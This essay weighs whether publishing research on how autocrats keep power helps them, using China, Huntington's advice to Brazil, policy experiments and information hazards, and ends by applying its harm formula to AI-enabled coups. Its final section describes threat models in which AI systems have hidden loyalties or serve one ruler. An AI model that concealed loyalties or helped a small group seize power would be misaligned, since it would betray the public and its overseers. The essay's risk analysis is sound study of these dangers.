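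Bloom's concern also differed from the party's. He worried about students who thought no set of values was better than another, while the party worries about people who question its version of history. Wang could still have taken from Bloom the more general argument that a political system is in danger once educated people stop believing in its founding principles. Experts also disagree about how much Wang matters. The China Project's *Who is the real Wang Huning?* introduced its guests with the remark that some people consider his influence vastly overestimated, while others think everyone in China lives in his world.

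Two links in the story are inferred, but it is still a useful guide to how scholarship might reach a ruler. A young professor read Bloom's book, adapted its argument and years later had a job in which leaders listened to him, so the argument could have reached Xi without his reading Bloom. Someone trying to predict who will misuse a paper would probably think of presidents and security chiefs and overlook a visiting scholar.

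The evidence that the party sought out foreign analysis is firmer for the 1960s. Chris Buckley of The New York Times, writing in the same collection as Dimitrov and Perry, describes how the propaganda department translated critiques of Soviet communism by authors such as Leon Trotsky and Friedrich Hayek. It printed them in plain grey covers for a restricted readership of scholars and officials, partly to find arguments for the party's quarrel with Moscow. One of the books was *The New Class* by Milovan Djilas, a Yugoslav dissident who described communist officials as a new ruling caste. During the Cultural Revolution the books spread much further, and young people whom Mao had sent to the countryside copied out Djilas's book by hand.

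Xi was one of those young people, and his 2021 remarks about a privileged bureaucratic group sound somewhat like Djilas. But Buckley says it is unclear whether Xi read any of the books, and Chinese historians had often made the same point since Djilas, so the resemblance is weak evidence that Xi learned from him. The translations are well established, though, and the party sought out its enemies' work because it expected to find something useful there.

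### Limits on what the party can learn

The party's need to justify its rule restricts what its analysts can tell it. Daniel Koss makes this argument about the party's own past in Chiu, Kardon and Kelly's *The Life of the Party* (2025). In 1981 the party's leaders formally blamed the disasters of Mao's rule partly on the concentration of power in one person. For decades afterwards, the party let fairly accurate histories circulate among officials while censoring what the public could read. As economic growth slowed in the 2010s, it relied more on its history to justify its rule and began to censor the research as well as the propaganda. Its 2021 resolution on party history glossed over the famine and the Cultural Revolution.

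Koss shows how this works in Hebei, a northern province. Inspectors spent two months in each of its two official history offices. They gave the party's office a list of 41 tasks, including monthly sessions to study Xi's latest statements, and told historians to clean up their own social media accounts. Koss concludes that the history now reaching officials is too misleading to help them make decisions.

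Something similar has happened to research on the Soviet Union. The historian Shen Zhihua bought a collection of Soviet archives in Russia in the early 1990s and once presented his findings to Jiang. According to The Diplomat, one of his former doctoral students says new restrictions have forced him to turn to other subjects. This fits Weyland's argument that organisations that demand uniformity draw worse lessons from events.

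These restrictions probably do less to stop the party from learning techniques. Koss notes that it still makes effective use of party cells, the small units it places inside companies and other organisations, because its organisers know from experience what they can and cannot do. A study of how to monitor officials more cheaply would not contradict any official account of the past, so an analyst could safely recommend it. Censorship may even make foreign research more valuable to the party, since its own scholars can no longer write frankly about some of the ways regimes fail. Officials could still use such work, though they would have to be careful about citing it.

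## Testing what changes when scholars' advice reaches officials

China's leaders commissioned research on the Soviet collapse, but the evidence that it influenced their later policies is mostly that the two are similar. Brazil's military government is a better test case. In 1972 one of its most senior officials asked Samuel Huntington, a political scientist at Harvard, how the regime could relax its rule without losing control. Huntington's written answer survives, so historians can compare what he recommended with what the generals did.

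Advice like this ought to have more influence than an ordinary publication, because an official had asked for it, Huntington wrote it specifically for Brazil, and he later discussed it in person with one of the country's most powerful men. If the generals still ignored it, they were unlikely to act on an unsolicited journal article.

More recent experiments show cause and effect more directly, because researchers randomly chose what information officials received. But most of the participants worked for elected governments or aid agencies, so applying the results to autocrats needs some justification.

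### Huntington's advice to Brazil

The Brazilian military had seized power in 1964. In late 1968 it issued a decree, known as AI-5, that suspended habeas corpus (the right to challenge a detention in court) in national security cases, and by 1972 it was torturing opponents on a large scale. Huntington's *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968) had argued that how effectively a government governs matters more than whether it is democratic. The book also discussed the 1964 coup and warned that officers who took power in such coups tended to be driven into increasing repression.

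Some Brazilians were reading Huntington. Lemos (2014), in *A Conexão Harvard e a Política de Descompressão*, notes that a major newspaper cited the book in an editorial in August 1972, and that a Swiss researcher in Brazil found people studying Huntington's theories "with interest" that year. But the invitation came through a friend, the Brazilian academic Cândido Mendes, who in October 1972 arranged a meeting with Leitão de Abreu, chief of staff to President Emílio Médici. Leitão hoped to succeed Médici and thought a plan for "decompression", the term for relaxing the regime, would help his chances. He asked Huntington how decompression could happen in an authoritarian system and which model would suit Brazil.

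Huntington's reply, "Approaches to Political Decompression", circulated among officials in 1973, though he never published it. In February 1974 he discussed it with General Golbery do Couto e Silva, who was about to become chief of staff to the next president, Ernesto Geisel.

Pereira (2021), in *Samuel P. Huntington, Brazilian ‘Decompression’ and Democracy*, uses Huntington's personal papers to reconstruct his advice. Huntington wanted to make Brazil's dictatorship more stable, not to end it. He recommended that the government first settle the rules for choosing presidents, then give powerful interest groups a larger role, and only then restore some civil and political rights. For the second step, he proposed a dominant party built on organised economic and social groups, much like the party that then controlled Mexico. Of the six foreign models he discussed, only Japan was a democracy,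 and it too had a dominant party.

| Huntington's advice | What the government did | Sign of influence? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Go gradually and keep control | Tried to do both | Weak, because the generals already wanted this |
| Settle the presidential succession first | Passed a law on the body that elected the president in 1973 | Unclear, because the order of events is uncertain |
| Avoid tying the process to one leader | Geisel became closely identified with it | No |
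| Build a dominant party | Allowed several parties from 1979 | No, it did the opposite |
| Restore rights last | Eased censorship in the mid-1970s and restored habeas corpus in January 1979, before the party reform | No, it reversed the order |

The succession law is the only specific measure that might have come from Huntington. The law is from August 1973, and a newspaper columnist was already hinting in March that Huntington had offered the government a sketch. This conflicts with Lemos, who dates the law to two months before the paper, which would rule Huntington out as the source. Even if the paper came first, the generals already knew that succession was a problem, because they had fought over it in 1966 and 1969.

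Pereira concludes that historians have greatly exaggerated Huntington's influence, and the men he advised agreed. In an interview shortly before he died in 1996, Geisel said that neither Huntington's talks with Leitão nor his later meetings with Golbery had produced any practical result. Golbery called the paper "pedestrian". Pereira acknowledges that both men had an interest in claiming the credit for themselves, but their verdicts fit what the government did. Huntington, in turn, had an interest in being seen as influential. In 2002 he wrote to Mendes with warm memories of "working with General Golbery to help Brazil on the path to democracy", although his paper had not recommended democracy.

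The generals had practical reasons to reject the dominant party. Geisel apparently remarked that it would make him look even more like a dictator than he was. Brazil had no tradition of one-party rule, and creating a dominant party would have meant strengthening one of the two legal parties at the other's expense, which was an awkward way to begin a political relaxation. Golbery preferred to let the opposition split into several parties. The columnist who mentioned Huntington's sketch in March 1973 suspected that even Huntington's admirers found it more naive than effective, because Huntington knew too little about Brazil.

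### Why some historians still credit Huntington

Lemos writes that Geisel and his successor, João Figueiredo, "rigorously" followed Huntington's prescription. He is mostly talking about the general approach, so he contradicts Pereira less than he seems to. Huntington had advised the government to move slowly, to avoid seeming to give in to pressure, and to co-opt potential opponents because that was less of a burden than repressing them. The government brought moderate opponents into the system while continuing to use violence against others. Lemos leaves Huntington's case for a single-party system out of the analysis because it had no real effect on events. He also says the paper's direct influence on the rulers is difficult, and perhaps unnecessary, to measure.

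Pereira agrees that the government's actions matched the general advice, but thinks the match was almost inevitable. The armed left had been defeated and the generals were in charge, so any change was going to be gradual. The two accounts can both be right about the facts. The government followed the advice that matched what the generals already thought and ignored or reversed most of the rest, so its actions are poor evidence that the paper changed anything.

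The two historians read the party reform of 1979 differently. Pereira sees allowing several parties as the opposite of building a dominant one. Lemos points out that Huntington had wanted the government to take the initiative in forming its own party and had expected the opposition to remain fragmented, which is roughly what the government was aiming for. But dividing the opposition is an old tactic. The dominant party was the unusual part of Huntington's proposal and so the best test of his influence, and the government rejected it.

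The order of the reforms fits another scholar's proposal better. Wanderley Guilherme dos Santos, a Brazilian political scientist, read Huntington's paper in 1973, disliked the idea of a dominant party and wrote his own proposal, which he presented in Congress that September. He put protecting judges, ending censorship and restoring habeas corpus before parties and elections. Hoeveler (2024), in *Pela manutenção da “obra da Revolução de 1964”*, describes parts of Santos's text as almost a literal translation of Huntington's, but the two men disagreed about the order of the reforms, and the government did what Santos suggested. That doesn't prove that Santos influenced the government either, but it shows how a confidential paper could affect public debate indirectly, by provoking a reader to write a different one.

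Huntington may also have had influence that a comparison of his advice with policy would miss. Pereira accepts that he helped to legitimise the decision to relax the regime and gave its leaders some foreign examples to consider. Hoeveler quotes Huntington's 1988 claim that political science had played a part in Brazil's transition. Leitão, who returned to government under Figueiredo in the early 1980s to replace Golbery, handed out copies of Huntington's paper to friends. The party reform had already happened by then, but the episode shows that officials may return to advice years after the government first ignored it.

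### Research given to mayors at random

The best experiment on whether research changes policy also comes from Brazil, by then a democracy. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with a national association of municipalities whose conventions attract thousands of mayors. Brazilian mayors have considerable power over local policy, so the experiment could test whether giving a mayor a research finding changed what the municipality did.

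At a convention in 2016, the researchers invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters reminding people to pay their taxes. A local presenter described studies showing that such letters work. In Peru, for instance, a simple reminder had increased compliance by 10 per cent, and one adding that most people pay on time had increased it by 20 per cent. The mayors also saw a sample letter and received a printed summary.

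About 38 per cent of the invited mayors attended. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal officials whether they were sending reminders. Among municipalities whose mayors had not been invited, 32 per cent were. Attending the session raised the probability of sending reminders by 10 percentage points. Since most invited mayors stayed away, every 100 invitations led to about four extra municipalities sending reminders.

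This is a large effect for a 45-minute talk, but the evidence itself may not have caused all of it. Some mayors may not have known that reminder letters existed, or the session may have made them think about tax collection. The session did not lead mayors to adopt another common tax policy, financial incentives for paying, which counts against the second explanation. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without any studies behind it might have worked just as well.

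The studies presented at the session were already available, some for many years, yet most municipalities in the comparison group were not using the letters. So publishing a finding is very different from having a trusted organisation explain it to the person who can use it. Estimates of a publication's effect have to allow for that difference, because most papers are never presented to officials in a session like this.

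A separate experiment tested whether officials want research at all. Researchers gave 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and let them trade some for the results of a study on early childhood programmes. On average, the officials gave up tickets worth about $36. After seeing a result, they moved their own estimate roughly a third of the way towards it, though about a quarter did not change their minds. They gave more weight to large studies than to small ones, but no more to studies from developing countries than to American ones. Officials whom the research had made more optimistic about the programmes were also willing to pay more for practical advice on setting one up.

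### Mistakes officials make with evidence

Officials who want research may still misread it. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, ran experiments at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops in cities including Lagos, Dakar and Mexico City. Of 526 eligible people, 162 took part between sessions, including government officials, aid agency staff and researchers. Each participant estimated how well a development programme would work and stated how sure they were, then saw new results and did both again. The experimenters randomly varied the size of the reported effect and its confidence interval, the range showing how precise the result is.

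Participants changed their minds more in response to good news than bad, and they paid too little attention to how precise the results were. Together, these errors could lead them to expect an effect almost 10 per cent larger than a perfectly logical reader with the same starting beliefs would. If that reader expected a programme to raise school attendance by 10 points, participants might expect nearly 11. They would also be too confident, with a range of likely effects 31 per cent narrower than it should be. Researchers made these mistakes about as much as government officials did.

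Hjort and colleagues found no such preference for good news among Brazilian officials. Vivalt and Coville's test is better designed for this question because they varied the results at random, whereas in the Brazilian experiment the large studies happened to report smaller effects than the small ones. But Vivalt and Coville's sample was much smaller, and people who attend workshops on evaluating programmes are unusually interested in evidence. In both experiments, officials took too little account of how precise a study was.

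Ideology can also distort judgement. In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri tested staff of the World Bank and Britain's development ministry. The staff interpreted evidence in ways that suited their political views, and their decisions changed when the experimenters described the same outcomes as losses instead of gains.

Autocrats' officials probably make these errors too, since the workshops attracted people from around the world, some of whom probably worked for authoritarian governments. If they do, interior ministry officials would be too impressed by a small pilot study of, say, a new way to monitor dissidents, and a paragraph of caveats would do little to restrain them. Vivalt and Coville found that participants paid more attention to precision when they saw sample sizes instead of confidence intervals, so presentation can help. But an author who wants a repressive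 government to ignore a finding has no reason to make it easier to interpret.

### What kinds of advice get adopted

Even governments that test a policy themselves often fail to adopt it. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Woojin Kim and the public policy scholar Elizabeth Linos followed 30 American cities that had run 73 randomised trials of changes to how they communicated with residents. The cities adopted the tested changes in only 27 per cent of cases. The strength of the evidence was a weak predictor of adoption. A much better predictor was whether the trial had altered something the city already sent out, such as a letter, or had required something new. Officials kept using revised letters because sending them was already part of their routine and didn't take the continued effort that a new letter required.

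Reminder letters to taxpayers have many of the same advantages. Hjort and colleagues chose them partly because they are cheap, simple and uncontroversial, and caution that a more expensive or difficult policy might not spread as easily. A mayor can approve a letter in an afternoon without rivals' support.

Huntington's proposal for a dominant party was also quite specific, so being specific is not enough to get advice adopted. To adopt it, Geisel would have had to rebuild the party system, persuade divided officers to accept the change and defend a model borrowed from Mexico. Pereira adds that the government needed guidance on how to respond to moves by hardliners and the opposition as they happened, but Huntington gave it a plan with fixed steps. Usable findings that take few resources to apply and fit into an organisation's existing work have a much better chance of being adopted than grand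 designs for a political system.

An obvious weakness of this comparison is that the stakes differ. One case involves a military government deciding how to survive and the others involve letters, so the stakes may explain the results as much as how demanding the advice was. Desperate rulers might also accept a demanding idea. Still, the pattern matters for the reassuring argument, because Huntington's failure in Brazil is little evidence of what would happen to a modest technical improvement. A method that makes an existing surveillance office slightly more efficient is more like the reminder letter than the Mexican party system.

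### Would autocrats behave like mayors?

Some of the mayors' behaviour would probably also occur in autocracies. Mayors who could not run again were as likely as others to attend the session and adopt the letters, so the wish to be re-elected does not seem to explain the result. Autocrats also want tax revenue, and mid-level officials in any government mostly do routine administration. Vivalt and Coville point out that senior policymakers often have no time to read research and rely on briefings from staff, which is presumably true of dictators too.

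Officials in an autocracy may trust research less than the Brazilian mayors did. The mayors heard about the letters from their own association, alongside well-known universities, at an event they had chosen to attend. A security service may suspect a foreign academic's motives, and a cautious official may not want colleagues to know that an idea came from abroad. But a ruler can order a whole country's police to adopt a method without persuading thousands of mayors one at a time. The average effect in Brazil is therefore a poor guide to the harm one powerful autocrat could do by adopting a method.

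An autocrat may also lack advisers who can recognise a useful finding. In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) offer an explanation based on a mathematical model. In the model, a ruler relies on an adviser to find out whether the regime is vulnerable. If it is, the ruler can survive by choosing a safe but less rewarding policy. A competent adviser can usually tell, but one who would do well under the opposition may falsely say that all is well, leaving the ruler to fall. A less competent adviser is never sure that the opposition would win, so betrayal is a worse bet.

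Suppose the regime is vulnerable one time in five. If an adviser who reads the signs correctly 90 per cent of the time sees a warning, the chance that the regime is vulnerable is about 69 per cent. For an adviser who is right only 60 per cent of the time, it is about 27 per cent. The first adviser has good reason to consider changing sides, but the second would probably be joining the losing side by doing so. A frightened ruler may therefore prefer the second adviser, even though the advice will be worse.

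Repression makes this problem worse over time. Rulers who have crushed their opponents can expect harsher treatment if they fall, so they accept less competence in exchange for loyalty. Egorov and Sonin use this to explain disastrous decisions such as the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. They write that before the invasion, Putin ignored military and foreign policy experts unless they supported the war. A model cannot show that this happened in Moscow, but they cite five empirical studies, in different settings, that confirm the basic trade-off between loyalty and competence.

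Many autocrats learn to read the outside world better and correct problems in their inner circle when the political risk is low. Soviet leaders knew that the KGB's reporting on the United States was biased, so they relied partly on their own impressions from meeting Americans. Saudi Arabia hired former advisers to Donald Trump before his visit in 2017. Spain's dictator, Francisco Franco, appointed capable economic reformers in the late 1950s, after almost two decades in power, although Egorov and Sonin note that repression had fallen sharply by then. These examples concern diplomacy and economics, and a ruler may be less willing to hear frank advice about how the regime could fall.

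Published research also lets rulers avoid part of the loyalty problem. A ruler who fears clever subordinates can take a method from a paper without giving its author a job, secrets or a chance to change sides. Somebody still has to find the paper and judge whether the method would work, and a ruler cannot learn from a paper whether his generals are currently plotting against him. But a loyal official of modest ability may be able to follow clear instructions for a method he could not have devised.

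The model also implies that new leaders are more worrying readers of this research than established dictators. A leader who recently came to power may still have brilliant advisers, and one who has not yet repressed anybody has less reason to fear them. Such a leader could make more use of new research than an ageing autocrat whose best advisers have gone.

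## Estimating what a publication adds to what rulers would learn anyway

The added effect of a publication is what it changes compared with what the same actor would have learned without it. A simple formula for the harmful part is:

added harm = N × r × (1 − c) × u

- **N** is the number of actors able to try to seize or entrench power. It includes sitting rulers, but also generals, ministers and anyone else with a realistic chance.
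- **r** is the share of those actors whom the publication reaches in usable form. A security chief whose staff summarise the method counts, but a president who only hears the title doesn't.
- **c** is the chance that an actor whom the publication reaches would have learned the same thing in time anyway, from peer events, colleagues, internal analysis or other publications.
- **u** is the rise in that actor's chance of success from knowing it.

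Multiplying the terms gives the expected number of extra successes. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, there are 20 actors, the paper reaches a quarter of them, and each actor who learns something new becomes 4 percentage points more likely to succeed.

| Step | If c = 0.9 | If c = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actors able to try | 20 | 20 |
| Actors the paper reaches (r = 0.25) | 5 | 5 |
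| Of those, actors who would not have learned it in time anyway | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Extra successes (u = 0.04) | 0.02 | 0.14 |

Suppose also that each actor has a 5 per cent chance of success without the paper, so one success is expected among the 20. To break even, the paper must prevent 2 per cent of that risk in the first case and 14 per cent in the second. Even 2 per cent is a large reduction for one paper to achieve, because its benefits must be discounted for similar reasons. Somebody has to read it and act on it, and defenders might have learned the same thing elsewhere. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) recommend this kind of comparison in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*. They advise researchers to consider how much new information would help both good and bad actors, and to disclose it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones.

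The estimate is very sensitive to c when c is high. If the true value is 0.8 rather than 0.9, the harm doubles, but if it is 0.2 rather than 0.3, the harm rises only from 0.14 to 0.16. Someone who defends a paper by arguing that rulers would learn its contents anyway therefore needs to be nearly certain that they would.

The formula counts all successes as equally bad, so a researcher who is mainly worried about one powerful state should apply it to that state alone. Also, c has to be estimated for the actors who would read the paper, not for all 20. Actors with research staff are the most likely both to find a paper and to work out its contents for themselves, so using an average for all 20 would overstate the harm.

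### Would they have learned it anyway, and when?

Researchers in other fields already use this argument. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) measures how easily people can manipulate AI search through what they post online. The paper justifies publication partly on the ground that companies already sell this service, so would-be manipulators can buy or observe the methods. But it withholds its templates for generating content because they would make misuse easier. The argument is thus much stronger for some parts of a paper than for others, and c needs a separate estimate for each part.

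A market is good evidence that c is high. So is open use, since a method that three governments already use in public is hardly a secret. The case for a high c is much weaker when nobody has tried the method. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, say that whether publishing helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on independent discovery outside the scientific community and on whether an adequate defence is possible. They warn against generalising from computer security, where disclosing a flaw often favours the defence. A software company can often fix a flaw in weeks, but a legislature may need years to close a gap in the law.

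The words "in time" in the definition of c matter because a lesson that actors would learn anyway can still do harm if they learn it earlier. Suppose that knowing a method raises an actor's chance of success by 0.4 percentage points a year, or 4 points over ten years, and that all five actors whom the paper reaches would have worked the method out three years later. The paper gives each of them three extra years with the method, worth 1.2 points, or 0.06 extra successes in total. That is three times the harm in the example where c was 0.9. Setting c at 1, because all five would have learned the method eventually, would put the harm at zero. A ruler who becomes entrenched during those three years may also stay entrenched after everyone else has learned the method.

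Bostrom (2011) makes a similar point about weapons in *Information Hazards*, a catalogue of ways true information can do harm. A country with overwhelming superiority in conventional arms might be unwise to rush to invent a fission bomb, because the secret would eventually leak and both sides would reach a more destructive kind of war sooner than necessary.

Timing can also favour publication. If a new safeguard takes four years to pass into law and rulers will discover the method in three, defenders who wait for the first abuse will be too late. Publishing now would give rulers the method three years earlier, but they would need at least the first year to work out how to use it, and the safeguard would arrive three years earlier than if defenders had waited. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly each side can act, and a researcher may know more about that than about c.

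### Ideas, attention and al-Qaeda

Bostrom explains why researchers cannot fully avoid the problem by leaving out the details or discussing only what is already public. A general idea can create a risk even without a detailed specification, which he calls an idea hazard. His example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which might be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Discussing public ideas can create an attention hazard by drawing notice to an especially potent one.

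Attention hazards exist because an adversary has many ways of doing harm and has to search for the best one. Defenders who concentrate on their worst vulnerability do part of that search for the adversary. So c should be the chance that this ruler would have picked the method out from everything else in a library, which may be a good deal lower than the chance that the ruler could have found it there.

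The best documented example comes from al-Qaeda. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, one of its leaders, wrote to the head of its military committee about biological weapons. He said the group had become aware of them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern. The message came to light because a journalist bought a looted computer in Kabul, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*. Zawahiri had also been reading a book on the subject and wanted colleagues to obtain other Western publications, so both public warnings and published analysis had reached him.

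George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, instead traced al-Qaeda's interest to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. If he is right, al-Qaeda learned from a dramatic event. Zawahiri's message is better evidence of his own reasons, since he was writing privately to a colleague and had nothing to gain by crediting the enemy. But he may not have been the first al-Qaeda leader to take an interest, and the attack in Tokyo could have influenced the others.

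The interest led to a programme. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a 2005 American inquiry into intelligence failures, describes the biological work as extensive, well organised and two years old by September 2001. It agrees with the intelligence agencies that al-Qaeda had only a limited ability to cause mass casualties with unconventional weapons. The group had trouble recruiting qualified scientists, and the American-led invasion of Afghanistan forced it to abandon its work there. Peter Bergen, writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), finds that terrorists since 2001 have managed only crude weapons of low lethality, though he expects AI and synthetic biology to make the task easier.

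The warnings reached an actor who meant to use them, but u in the formula was very small. The war makes it impossible to know how far the programme would have got. A ruler would also start from a much better position than al-Qaeda did, with ministries, a budget and specialists who can be ordered to help, so a ruler's u could be considerably higher.

A warning can have this effect without a vivid event because frequent repetition can also make an option easy to recall. A warning also carries information that an event may lack, since an enemy who keeps worrying about a weapon presumably thinks it would work. And it can point to something that nobody has done yet. Some warnings are also vivid. The Combating Terrorism Center's article suggests that Zawahiri may have had in mind a 1997 television appearance in which the American defence secretary, William Cohen, used a household item as a prop.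 Bostrom has a separate term, evocation hazard, for the risk that a vivid presentation activates psychological processes that the same content in dry prose would not.

A journal article draws much less attention than a defence secretary on television, so its own attention hazard is probably small. The larger risk may be that it persuades ministers and journalists to repeat the warning for years. Conspicuous secrecy does not solve this problem, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. Bostrom cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

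### Reading leaves few traces

The term r is the hardest of the four to estimate from history, because private reading leaves fewer traces than public events do. Rulers mention Qaddafi in speeches, but an official who finds a useful article may pass on the idea in a briefing that does not name its source.

To illustrate how misleading this could be, suppose that a group of rulers took ten lessons from events and ten from published analysis. If eight of the lessons from events left a public trace, but only one of the lessons from analysis did, a historian would find nine lessons and attribute eight of them to events. Published analysis would seem to account for one ninth of what the rulers learned, when it accounted for half.

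Al-Qaeda's programme shows that even determined investigators can miss this kind of learning. American intelligence agencies had been watching the group for years, but an official told the WMD Commission that they had "entirely missed" the size and scope of its main biological project. The official said they might still not have appreciated it without "a couple key pieces of paper" found in Afghanistan. The papers at one training camp included scientific articles. Political scientists who study interior ministries can't search their offices, so their failure to find evidence that officials read research should lower an estimate of r only slightly.

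Even if some reading is hidden, r could still be low. Most papers have few readers, and the experiment with Brazilian mayors suggests that useful findings can go unused for years until somebody explains them to officials. The estimate therefore needs a wide range for r. If c is 0.3 and the other values stay the same, an r of 0.05 gives 0.028 extra successes and an r of 0.5 gives 0.28. The paper would then have to prevent between 3 and 28 per cent of the existing risk, so the same decision may look sensible or reckless depending on the value of r.

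There is a little direct evidence that academic work on the fall of autocrats reaches people close to them. Treisman (2020), in the article *Democracy by mistake*, published in an American political science journal, argued that most transitions to democracy happened because rulers blundered. In a later essay of the same name in the magazine Asterisk, Treisman recalls that the article quickly became popular with opposition sympathisers in Russia and Belarus. A Kremlin-friendly television talk show also spent an evening debating it, with loyal guests attacking the argument. This shows that the article got the attention of the regime's supporters, but not that they used it.

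### How much could a ruler gain?

Treisman's article is also the best available evidence on u, because it examines how often better decisions might have kept autocrats in power. It covers 270 episodes of democratisation between 1800 and 2015. Treisman counted a ruler's choice as a mistake if another feasible course had a better expected result at the time, so a reasonable gamble that failed did not count. On average across eight definitions of democratisation, mistakes probably contributed to 74 per cent of cases (range 67 to 85 per cent). Rulers deliberately chose democracy in 23 per cent, and lost power without making a clear mistake in only 3 per cent.

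These classifications depend on Treisman's own reading of the history, but he used more than 2,000 sources, and an assistant who independently classified 14 of the episodes agreed with him on nearly all of them. Half of the cases involved at least two mistakes, so discounting a doubtful one would often leave the classification unchanged.

The table shows how often several kinds of mistake occurred. Its last column is a rough judgement about what could have prevented them, and is not part of Treisman's findings.

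| Mistake | Share of democratisations | What the ruler lacked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alienating the army or security services | 26% | Mostly private knowledge of particular officers |
| Repression that strengthened the opposition | 22% | Partly general knowledge, which research could supply |
| Mishandling an election or referendum | 22% | Honest information about opinion at home, and sometimes technique |
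| A major failure in foreign policy | 17% | Knowledge of how a particular government would react |
| Promoting a secret reformer or a weak defender of the regime | 8% | Private knowledge of colleagues |

Rulers evidently have much room to improve, but 74 per cent is not an estimate of u. Treisman looked only at cases in which democracy emerged, and warns that he is making no general causal claim. The data leave out rulers who made the same mistakes and survived, as well as those who lost power to another autocrat. If surviving rulers blundered just as often, the figure by itself would give little reason to think that avoiding mistakes helps much. A ruler who corrected one mistake might also be left with another that was just as dangerous. A published paper can do little about mistakes that rulers make because they don't know what their own generals think.

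Experienced rulers may have little to gain from such a list. In a Bloomberg View column about an early version of the study, *History Is Filled With Self-Destructing Dictators* (2017), Leonid Bershidsky called Treisman's catalogue of errors a "useful handbook for authoritarians", but added that Putin behaved as if he had read the paper before Treisman wrote it. For a ruler like that, c is close to 1. Rulers may also know the list without following it. It includes overconfident wars, and five years after the column Putin launched the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

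Learning can also weaken a ruler's position, which makes u negative. Augusto Pinochet's advisers in Chile were shaken when Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines fell after a fraudulent election in 1986. They decided that their best defence was to make fraud impossible, and Pinochet lost his own plebiscite in 1988. Leopoldo Galtieri, who led Argentina's military government, said in 1981 that earlier juntas had been wrong to see elections as the solution. Instead of holding elections, he invaded the Falkland Islands, assuming that Britain would not fight. The defeat forced him to resign.

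The share of democratisations that involved mistakes by rulers rose from 59 per cent in the period up to 1926 to 79 per cent in the period since 1963, even though later rulers had many more falls to study and more political science to read. This is weak evidence that rulers learn badly, because the data cover only democratisations, and rulers who learned well would have stayed in power.

Pinochet and Galtieri both failed after drawing lessons from what had happened to other rulers. If anything, their failures suggest that published analysis could have helped them rather than misled them too. Pinochet's advisers, for example, could have learned from a careful comparison of many elections not to rely on the example of the Philippines. The less reliably rulers learn from events, the more they could gain from good research, which weakens the argument that research is harmless because rulers learn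 from events.

Rulers can also misapply research. Suppose that three of every four rulers who use a paper raise their chance of success by 6 percentage points, and the fourth misunderstands it and loses 2 points. The average gain is still 4 points, the value of u in the first example. But the formula counts only successes, so it leaves out the harm done by rulers who fail. A ruler who misunderstands a paper on repression may kill many people before losing power.

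## Applying the estimate to research on AI-enabled entrenchment

In Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three developments that could let a small group, or even one person, seize power over a country:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. Even dictators currently depend on other people, who can refuse to help.
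- Somebody could build AI systems with hidden loyalties, which would appear to serve the law and the public but secretly serve one person or group.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, cyberattacks or weapons design.

All of this requires AI much more capable than any that existed when the report came out. Loyal workforces and hidden loyalties also matter only once governments or armed forces rely on AI. So the report is mostly about things nobody has done yet.

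Other researchers study what governments already do with AI. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six systems from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. The systems include number-plate readers, facial-recognition vans and a Chinese predictive policing platform. The researchers found that the same features help authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, such as rules too weak to deter misuse and users whose poor compliance made human oversight meaningless. They had expected these features to differ a lot between the two.

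### What rulers could learn from events

A ruler who wants to use AI for surveillance or censorship can watch other governments do it and buy much of the technology on an international market. So c, the chance that this ruler would learn the methods without a particular paper, is high. Sania and colleagues worked from procurement notices, investigative journalism and other public sources, which a security service could also collect. Their comparison may add more than their facts do. For example, they conclude that a system split between many organisations can escape oversight because nobody is clearly accountable for it, which a ruler wouldn't learn from seeing a neighbouring government install cameras.

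The reassuring argument is weakest for Forethought's three developments, because no ruler has taken power through any of them, so rulers can't learn about them from what happened to their peers. Rulers may pay more attention to vivid events than to dry analysis when they have both, but a ruler who wants to know about hidden loyalties has only the analysis.

Mubarak's generals abandoned him, and Assad's army refused to fight. A ruler who has noticed this hardly needs a paper to see the appeal of AI soldiers that cannot refuse orders. Loyal AI could also spare rulers the trade-off between competence and loyalty that Egorov and Sonin describe. So c is probably fairly high for the idea of a loyal AI workforce. But u, the gain in a ruler's chance of success, could be much larger than for any surveillance system, so overestimating c is more dangerous.

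The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

| Content | Closest precedent | Chance that a ruler would learn it anyway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surveillance, predictive policing and censorship | Many governments use them | High |
| Internet shutdowns | Many governments have ordered them | High |
| Loyal AI workforces | Armies that deserted their rulers, which show the problem but not the solution | Fairly high for the idea, lower for how to achieve it |
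| Hidden loyalties | Laboratory demonstrations of AI that conceals its goals | High for AI developers, low for most other people |
| Exclusive access to powerful AI | The restricted release of Claude Mythos in 2026 | High for the idea, lower for how to gain power from it |

### Claude Mythos as a demonstration

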